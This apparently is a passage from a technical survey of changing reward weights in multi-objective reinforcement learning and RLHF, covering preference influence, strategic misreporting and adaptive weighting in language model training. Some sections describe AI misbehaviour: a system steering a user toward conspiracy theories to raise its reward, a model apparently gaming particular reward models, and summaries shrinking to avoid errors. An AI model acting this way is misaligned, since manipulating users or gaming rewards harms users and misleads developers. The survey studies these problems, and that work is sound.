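| The current state | applies the weights to each reward | applies today's weights to later rewards |
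| A user's decisions | plans over states and weights together | assumes that the current weights will last |
| Rewards in this run (ESR) | remembers them | forgets them |
| Averages over runs (SER) | counts past risks | scores only what can still happen |
| Stakeholders' beliefs | updates the starting weights | resets the weights after an observation |
| Stakeholders' patience | updates the weights at each step | uses the same weights every day |

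The Space Traders agent abandoned the best plan in this way at planet B. In the cake example, a robot that resets to equal weights after seeing a red cake scores splitting it at 20 and giving it all to Alice at 15, so it splits the cake and breaks the bet. Historical discounting deliberately allows some inconsistency to be fairer to later decision makers.

### When the agent can change what people want

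A time-consistent agent can still do harm if its weights follow people's current preferences, because it may gain by changing those preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the agent's action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ. Changing objective weights are a special case, in which θ is the weight vector w and R_θ is w·r.

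In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100. Once he has seen them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further exposure at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 and the system shows him conspiracy theories at all H steps, the total of his ratings at the time is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

If there are three or more steps, a system that maximizes this total will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start. An agent maximizes the same total if it plans over both states and weights and values each reward using the weights in force when the reward arrives.

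Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The third column of the table assumes that Bob isn't yet a conspiracy theorist.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those at that step | Shows him conspiracy theories if H > 2 | Often rewards influence |
| Final reward | Those at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories, even if H = 1 | Ignores all earlier objections |
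| Initial reward | Those at the start | Nothing | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Nothing | Can't help people improve on their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, which must follow their natural course | Nothing | May permit little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those at that step, with no planning ahead | Nothing | Less capable, and can still reward influence |
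| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Someone has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | All those he could have | Nothing | Often permits only inaction |

Judging everything by initial preferences doesn't reliably prevent influence. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system will keep him one, even if he later wants to stop. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though his reward under his new preferences is −10 per step.

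Limiting how far ahead the system plans can remove one incentive for influence and create another. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for problems with two possible reward functions, no randomness and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the change raises the long-run average of real-time reward, influence is optimal for a system that maximizes that reward over a long enough horizon, because the gain at every step eventually outweighs any initial loss. A short horizon removes this incentive but can encourage clickbait, which raises a user's reward immediately and erodes their trust later. Only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

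Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a remedy. It allows the system to influence people only if its policy scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function they could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, it chooses one that no other passing policy Pareto-dominates. The drawback is that a single reward function can rule out a policy. Under Bob's original preferences, any exposure to conspiracy theories scores worse than inaction, so the system can only do nothing.

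A less cautious rule would need a judgement about which preference changes are good, and the model doesn't include one. Its numbers would be the same if the example involved a good teacher leading a student to love a difficult subject they first disliked, instead of conspiracy theories.

The model also assumes that the designer knows all the reward functions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether people's answers reveal stable preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an algorithm learns a reward function from people's judgements of an AI system's outputs. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The "initial preferences" that an agent is supposed to protect may therefore depend partly on how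 someone asked the question.

### Lying about preferences

Even people with stable preferences may have reason to misreport them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people and two objectives. The first person cares only about objective 1, with weights (1,0), and the second only about objective 2, with weights (0,1). Action a yields (½,½) and action b yields (¾,0).

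If both are honest, the combined weights are (1,1), so a scores 1 and b scores ¾. The agent chooses a, and each person gets ½. If the first person instead claims weights of (1,−1), the combined weights become (1,0). Now a scores ½ and b scores ¾, so the agent chooses b. The first person gets ¾ and the second gets nothing. A similar lie works against an agent that maximizes the utility of the worst-off person.

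The harm to others can be much larger than the liar's gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a case in which one person exaggerates their interest in something that nobody, including them, cares much about. With suitable numbers, total welfare falls from almost 1 to 0.01, and the liar gains only the remaining 0.01.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k people, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best possible welfare. The proof treats the learning algorithm as a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a single voter must decide every result if at least three options can win and nobody can gain by lying. Suppose each person has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, but all share a second choice worth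 almost 1 to each. The deciding voter's favourite gives a total welfare of about 1, while the shared second choice gives almost k. The bound also holds for randomized methods.

Better results require extra assumptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each person's weights, taking the median for each objective, and choosing the policy with the best worst-case result within the margin of error. If three people put weights of 1, 2 and 6 on an objective, the third can raise the mean from 3 to 21 by claiming 60, but the median stays at 2.

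With d objectives and n comparisons from each person, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided that the comparisons cover all the policies a lie could bring about. The welfare lost is at most proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

ignoring logarithmic factors and how well the data cover the best policy. Adding people reduces the first term, but doubling their number also means that each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant.

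The median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If two people put a weight of −1 on an objective and a third puts +10 on it, the total is +8 but the median is −1, so the agent works against the objective. The method also assumes that the agent can set the average level of each objective independently. The agent can then maximize every objective with a positive weight and minimize every one with a negative weight. This rules out conflicts between objectives, such as iron and copper, which are the reason for using multi-objective methods. Kleine Buening and colleagues support the method with proofs, not experiments.

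Two other 2026 papers locate the incentive to lie in how RLHF combines people's answers:

- *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points to earlier work showing that RLHF can implicitly use the Borda count, a voting rule in which an option's score depends on how often it beats the others. A voter can then help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.
- *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if people can misreport only which option they prefer, and not how strongly, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue separately. The cost is again the loss of information about strength.

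Payments are another remedy for misreporting. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) proves that, when training maximizes total welfare without payments, groups have a reason to misreport in most circumstances. A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment charges each person for the loss their report causes the others. In the two-person example, if the first person reports honestly, they pay nothing and keep ½. If they lie, the second person loses ½, so the first pays ½ and keeps only ¼.

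This requires everyone's utility to be measurable in money, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also mentions peer prediction, which uses payments to get honest opinions when nobody can immediately check the answers.

When weights depend on past rewards, a stakeholder can also gain by underreporting what they have received. Suppose utility is the sum of logarithms and two stakeholders have received 6 and 2 units so far. Their marginal weights are 1/6 and 1/2, so the next unit should go to the second. If the first hides five units, the agent sees totals of 1 and 2 and gives the next unit to the first stakeholder, who already has more.

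### Lying about beliefs

When weights depend on beliefs, stakeholders can gain by misreporting what they expect. Critch and Russell rule this out by assuming that all stakeholders know one another's beliefs, and the cake example shows how important that assumption is. Bob thinks the cake has a 10% chance of being red, but he could tell the robot 50%.

If the cake is red, Alice's share of the weight is now 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. That is below the threshold of 2/3, so the robot splits the cake. If the cake is green, Bob's share is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83, so he still gets all of it. Based on his real beliefs, Bob expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29 instead of 27. Alice expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than the 20 she would get from an equal split.

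Alice can protect herself by also claiming 50%. The weights then never change, the robot always splits the cake, and each gets 20, so the opportunity to lie has removed the whole advantage of the bet. Critch suggests that one stakeholder could trade some of their weight for another's information. This might restore part of the advantage, at the expense of the stakeholder who gives up weight.

### Leaving when the weights turn

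Stakeholders who report honestly may still leave once they know they have lost, as the losing stakeholder's forecast in the FrozenLake test suggests. Suppose Alice and Bob can each withdraw with half of the cake after seeing whether it is red or green. Bob will withdraw if it is red, because he has then lost, and Alice will withdraw if it is green for the same reason. Each again gets 20 instead of an expected 27.

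Under ESR, the stakeholder who has already been served may be the one to leave. Suppose iron and copper clients jointly own the mining equipment, and the agent visits the iron site on the first day and the copper site on the second. After the first day, the iron clients have all three tonnes they will get from this run, so they lose nothing by taking back their half of the equipment. If the agent spends both days at the mixed site, both groups have a reason to stay, but each gets two tonnes instead of three.

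The alternative is to bind everyone in advance, for example with a deposit they lose if they leave. This preserves the better plan, but someone has to enforce it against people who now regret it, and outsiders may side with them. Andreoni and colleagues asked people to divide ten blue lottery tickets between two equally deserving households, A and B, when A already held ten red tickets. Most gave all ten to B, so that each household had an even chance. When they learned that the winning ticket was blue, most wanted to divide the blue tickets equally, which raises A's overall chance of winning to 75%.

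About 40% of the subjects preferred to commit to their first choice, and about 30% preferred to keep the option of changing it. But those who tended to switch were more likely to want that option. Even when subjects had to state their whole plan in advance, many asked for an equal division if the winning ticket was among those they had allocated. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is to consistently prefer a simple rule, which is to treat people equally at the moment of decision, whatever this does to the original odds. They expect the same pattern in public policy, where a society might agree on equal opportunities and then agree to change the rules once it knows who has lost. Their examples include health insurance for people who are already ill and the order in which patients receive organs.

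## Whether changing the weights helps in training language models

Developers often train a language model on several rewards at once. For example, a model that solves math problems may earn one reward for a correct answer, another for a short one and a third for clear reasoning. Here a run is a single response, the prompt is the starting state, and the model usually receives its rewards when the response is complete.

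Most developers add up these rewards with fixed weights. Researchers have tried to replace fixed weights in three different ways:

- An algorithm changes the weights during training to reach a better compromise. Users get one finished model and never see the weights.
- Users choose the weights at run time, and the model adapts its responses.
- The weights depend on the prompt. Accuracy might count more in a question about prices than in small talk.

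To be useful, weights that change only during training must produce a better finished model than fixed weights do. User-chosen and prompt-dependent weights change what counts as a good response, so they can be useful even if fixed weights are the best way to train for any one compromise between objectives.

### Two ways to move the weights during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, give two reasons for changing the weights during training. The first is that a weighted sum misses solutions where the Pareto front has a dent. This argument is weaker here than in the mining example, because a language model samples its responses at random, and randomizing removes the dents unless the network can't represent the right mixture. The second is that models learn some objectives faster than others, so fixed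 weights waste effort on objectives the model has already learned. In their tests, a model trained only for brevity reached its best length after about 165 steps, while one trained only for clarity needed more than 240.

Their hypervolume-guided method starts with weights from the user. After each training step, it tests the model and calculates ΔHV, the amount by which the new result increases the hypervolume of the best results so far. It then multiplies all rewards in the next step by

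0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV).

The multiplier is 0.5 if there is no progress and approaches 2 if there is a lot. It is the same for every objective, so the ratios between the weights never change. The method mainly makes larger updates when training is going well.

Even this effect should disappear with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gives each answer an advantage, which determines how much more or less likely the answer becomes:

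advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO cancels any constant scaling of the rewards. For example, doubling all the rewards doubles both the numerator and the denominator of each advantage, so the advantages stay the same.

The gradient-based method does change the ratios, and it needs no preferences from the user. Let g_i be the gradient of objective i, the direction in parameter space that improves this objective fastest. At each step the method updates

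w_i ← w_i · exp(c g_i·(g₁ + g₂ + …)),

where c is a step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points in a direction that also helps the others. Suppose the gradients are (2,0) for accuracy, (1,1) for clarity and (−1,1) for brevity. They add up to (2,2), so the inner products are 4, 4 and 0. With c = 0.1 and equal starting weights, accuracy and clarity rise to about 0.37 each and brevity falls to 0.25.

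### Better weights or better settings?

Lu and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen3-8B, using the Math500 problem set. They trained it with the policy gradient algorithms GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO. The clarity reward checked for explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second". The fixed weightings gave accuracy a weight of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 and split the rest equally between brevity and clarity.

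The hypervolume-guided method beat the corresponding fixed weights on all three objectives in four of nine comparisons and had mixed results in the other five. With GRPO and a weight of 0.5 on accuracy, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and the average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. Since the multiplier should make no difference under GRPO, gains of this size may be ordinary variation between runs.

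The gradient-based method seems to do better. With GRPO it matched the best fixed weighting in accuracy (83.6%) and produced much shorter answers (650 tokens instead of 831). However, the team changed two training settings for this experiment, using a learning rate that shrinks over time and effectively turning off the clipping that limits how far one update can change the model. The theory behind the gradient-based method calls for both changes, but fixed weights did much worse with them. The table compares the results for a weight of 0.25 on accuracy. Each cell shows accuracy, length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the Pareto-optimal checkpoints from training.

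| Algorithm | Fixed weights, original settings | Fixed weights, new settings | Gradient-based, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.7% / 650 / 0.970 | 83.5% / 842 / 0.950 | 83.6% / 650 / 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | 77.8% / 676 / 0.985 | 75.5% / 1361 / 0.825 | 80.2% / 1202 / 0.868 |
| RLOO | 83.0% / 565 / 0.967 | 83.0% / 824 / 0.940 | 82.0% / 701 / 0.980 |

With GRPO, fixed weights under the original settings do as well as the gradient-based method. With RLOO, fixed weights give slightly higher accuracy and shorter answers. The gradient-based method is clearly more accurate only with REINFORCE, and its answers there are nearly twice as long. Most of its apparent advantage therefore comes from testing fixed weights under settings that don't suit them.

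The comparison also depends on which fixed weights were used. During training, the weight on brevity fell to about 0.2, and most of that reduction was added to the weight on accuracy. If the weights settle, training ends where small changes to the model no longer improve the weighted sum under the final weights. The obvious comparison is a model trained with those final weights from the start, but none of the three fixed weightings matched them.

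The gradient-based method reached its Pareto-optimal results about six steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70, but each step takes longer because the method computes a separate gradient for each objective. He et al. measured 159–189% more time per step with two objectives.

For some models, neither method helped much. When Lu and colleagues trained Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy consistently fell as answers became shorter. They suggest that these models may have too little capacity to learn both objectives, or that pretraining has left little room for improvement.

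### When easy objectives crowd out hard ones

Two members of the team later ran a broader comparison. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that a small training step changes the average reward for objective m by approximately

η · Cov(r_m, s),

where η is the step size, s is the weighted score and the covariance is over the responses the model currently gives. An objective improves if responses that score well overall also tend to score well on that objective.

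This can make accuracy fall even if the best response is good at everything. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answers:

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Clarity | Share at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, unclear and correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Short, clear and wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 39% |
| Short, clear and correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |

With equal weights, the scores are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In the idealized update that Lu and Jiang analyse, each step multiplies an answer's share by exp(ηs), where s is its score, and then rescales the shares. With η = 0.1, accuracy falls from 61% to 28% after 60 steps because the wrong answers displace the long correct ones. It recovers to 95% after 200 steps as the best answer gains most of the share. A real model may not recover, because it samples only a few answers per question and may rarely produce the best one.

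Giving accuracy a weight of ½ prevents the fall, because the first two answers then tie. An adaptive method could find this weight during training, but a designer could also find it by trying several fixed weights.

Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining rewards, including equal fixed weights and the gradient-based method, and a new method of their own. In 19 of 30 runs on MATH-500 with REINFORCE, accuracy fell substantially from its peak while another objective improved. Eighteen of those runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models. One of these models reached 53.5% accuracy when trained for accuracy alone, but 35.9% when trained for all three objectives with equal weights.

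The best evidence for adaptive weights came from training another model, Qwen3-1.7B. With equal fixed weights, its accuracy fell 20 percentage points from its peak, while eight of the nine other methods improved all three objectives. But when Lu and Jiang switched from REINFORCE to GRPO, accuracy with equal weights no longer dropped this way, and their new method only matched it, at 62%.

That method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. On one of the Qwen2.5 models, it raised final accuracy to 43.5%, from 35.8% with equal weights, but the brevity score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. The target was so high that COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until that weight was 74% of the total. Much of the gain could come from favoring accuracy over the other objectives, so a fixed weight of 74% on accuracy would be a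 fairer comparison than equal weights. On easier mathematics problems, where all the objectives improved together, COVER had slightly lower accuracy than equal weights (83.0% against 84.8%).

COVER also failed to prevent one of the worst collapses. When Lu and Jiang trained a model to write summaries that were both faithful and complete, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four, and summaries that short contain few errors because they make almost no claims.

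### Normalizing each reward

Another approach is to change the scale of the rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO loses information when it adds the rewards before normalizing them. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other answer earns one reward or both. GDPO normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results, so an answer that earns both rewards gets an advantage of 1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the batch.

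Dividing a reward by its standard deviation is equivalent to giving it a weight. If 8 of 16 answers to a question are correct, the correctness reward has a weight of about 2, which rises to about 4 if only one is correct. GDPO therefore changes the weights from question to question without the designer setting them.

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. They also tested a length reward that the model earns only if its answer is correct. The table shows the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

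| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With either length reward, GDPO improved both measures, which a different trade-off alone would not explain. On the easier MATH problems, the two algorithms had almost the same accuracy.

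The conditional reward is a nonlinear utility that applies to each response, as under ESR. Brevity has no marginal weight if the answer is wrong and a positive one if it is right. Changing ordinary weights had much less effect. When the team reduced the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of over-long answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and they saw a clear effect only when they reduced it to 0.25. Small weight changes may therefore do little when one objective is much easier than another.

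He et al. see a remaining problem in GDPO. Once a model has nearly mastered an objective, the small differences left in that reward are mostly noise, and normalizing magnifies them. Their method, SAW, weights each reward in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean. If a model earns one reward 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, these ratios are 1/3 and 3, which give weights of 0.1 and 0.9 when scaled to sum to 1.

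He and colleagues tested SAW on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that learned to call software tools. Compared with equal weights, SAW raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points and added less than 3% to the training time. The gradient-based method of Lu and colleagues helped in three of four settings, but reduced the larger model's accuracy under GRPO from 36.3% to 35.6%. Equal weights were the only fixed weights in this comparison. He and colleagues averaged four evaluations of each model, which doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

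### Weights from the user or the prompt

Like the weight-conditioned policies described earlier, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains a single model for different weights, in this case a language model that takes the user's weights in its prompt. An adversary chooses the weights used in training, so that unusual preferences aren't neglected. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as many as any other method in the comparison, and the model had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives.

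The experimenters also scored the same responses with reward models that they hadn't used in training. Their method stayed ahead, but one competitor, RiC, did much worse than it had with the original reward models. RiC had apparently learned to score well on particular reward models rather than to become more helpful or harmless. This problem can't be seen in comparisons that use the same reward models for training and testing.

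*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) looks for a small portfolio of models that serves many users' weights, much like the policies stored by the 2005 method. *MATO* (2026) adjusts the weights while the model is writing. It starts with the user's weights, estimates how much reward the unfinished response has earned on each objective, and gives more weight to the neglected ones. A setting controls how far the weights can move from the user's choice. Like an ESR agent, this method has to track accumulated rewards during the run.

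Weights can also depend on the prompt without any instruction from the user. In *One Model, Multiple Goals* (2026), a shopping assistant learned from rewards for qualities such as naturalness, relevance and reasoning. Training gave more weight to reasoning when a request involved numbers or facts about the customer, and more to naturalness in open-ended conversations. Since the prompt is part of the state, these weights are state-dependent, and a single reward can replace the weighted rewards.

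### Groups that want different responses

When users disagree about what makes a good response, ordinary RLHF averages their preferences before training the language model, which can hide what a minority prefers. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a single reward model to predict which of two responses simulated users from two groups would prefer. When the groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, it correctly predicted 72% of that group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than chance.

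Their alternative has two stages:

1. Learn a separate reward model for each group. The algorithm assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains the models on their assigned users, and repeats.
2. Train the language model. Before each update, find the group with the lowest average reward and improve the model for that group.

All the weight therefore goes to whichever group is currently worst off. This is maximin under SER, since it compares averages over many responses.

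The team tested this on Tulu2-7B with three pairs of groups. GPT-4 simulated the users and judged how often the trained model's responses were better than the original model's. The table shows the reported win rates, averaged over the three pairs.

| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, A ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

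The separate reward models were trained on data with equal numbers of users in each group, so the second row is the fairest comparison. In that row, maximin's advantage is only 1.4 points for group A and 4.3 for group B. Each original win rate is based on 50 prompts and so has a standard error of about 7 points, which makes even the average over three pairs imprecise.

The experiment also changes two things at once, because maximin both uses separate reward models and moves the weights. Testing a fixed weighted sum of the same reward models would show which change helps. In theory, the fixed sum could do just as well as maximin. *MPO* (2025) describes maximin training as weighted-sum training in which an adversary chooses the weights. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which makes the best policy for any given weights unique and so avoids the ties that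 caused trouble in the three-action example. If training finds the exact optimum, some fixed weights therefore produce the same model as maximin, and moving the weights is a way to find them.

A separate reward model for a small group has little data to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) addresses this by learning what the groups' preferences have in common and using it to improve the estimates for each group. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also attributes the harm to minorities to the way RLHF learns rewards, and argues for preserving the differences between groups' preferences at that stage. Changing the weights later cannot restore differences that a reward model has averaged away.

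The formula for combining rewards may matter less. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained separate preference models for 12 principles, such as factuality and toxicity, using feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Williams compared a weighted sum with the minimum, a softer version of the minimum, a low quantile, the median, the geometric mean and an average with a penalty for disagreement. Every formula did better than a single preference model, but the differences between the formulas were indistinguishable from noise. The weighted sum was a strong baseline because Williams had fitted its weights to human preference data.

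Correlations between the principles may explain part of this result. If one response scores higher than another on every principle, any formula that increases with every score will prefer it. The result may not carry over to groups that want opposite things. The comparison also used versions of GPT-2-medium, a small language model from 2019.

Avoiding sycophancy was the only principle with a negative fitted weight, which means people tended to prefer the more sycophantic response. With separate preference models, a developer can set that weight to zero or make it positive without collecting the feedback again.
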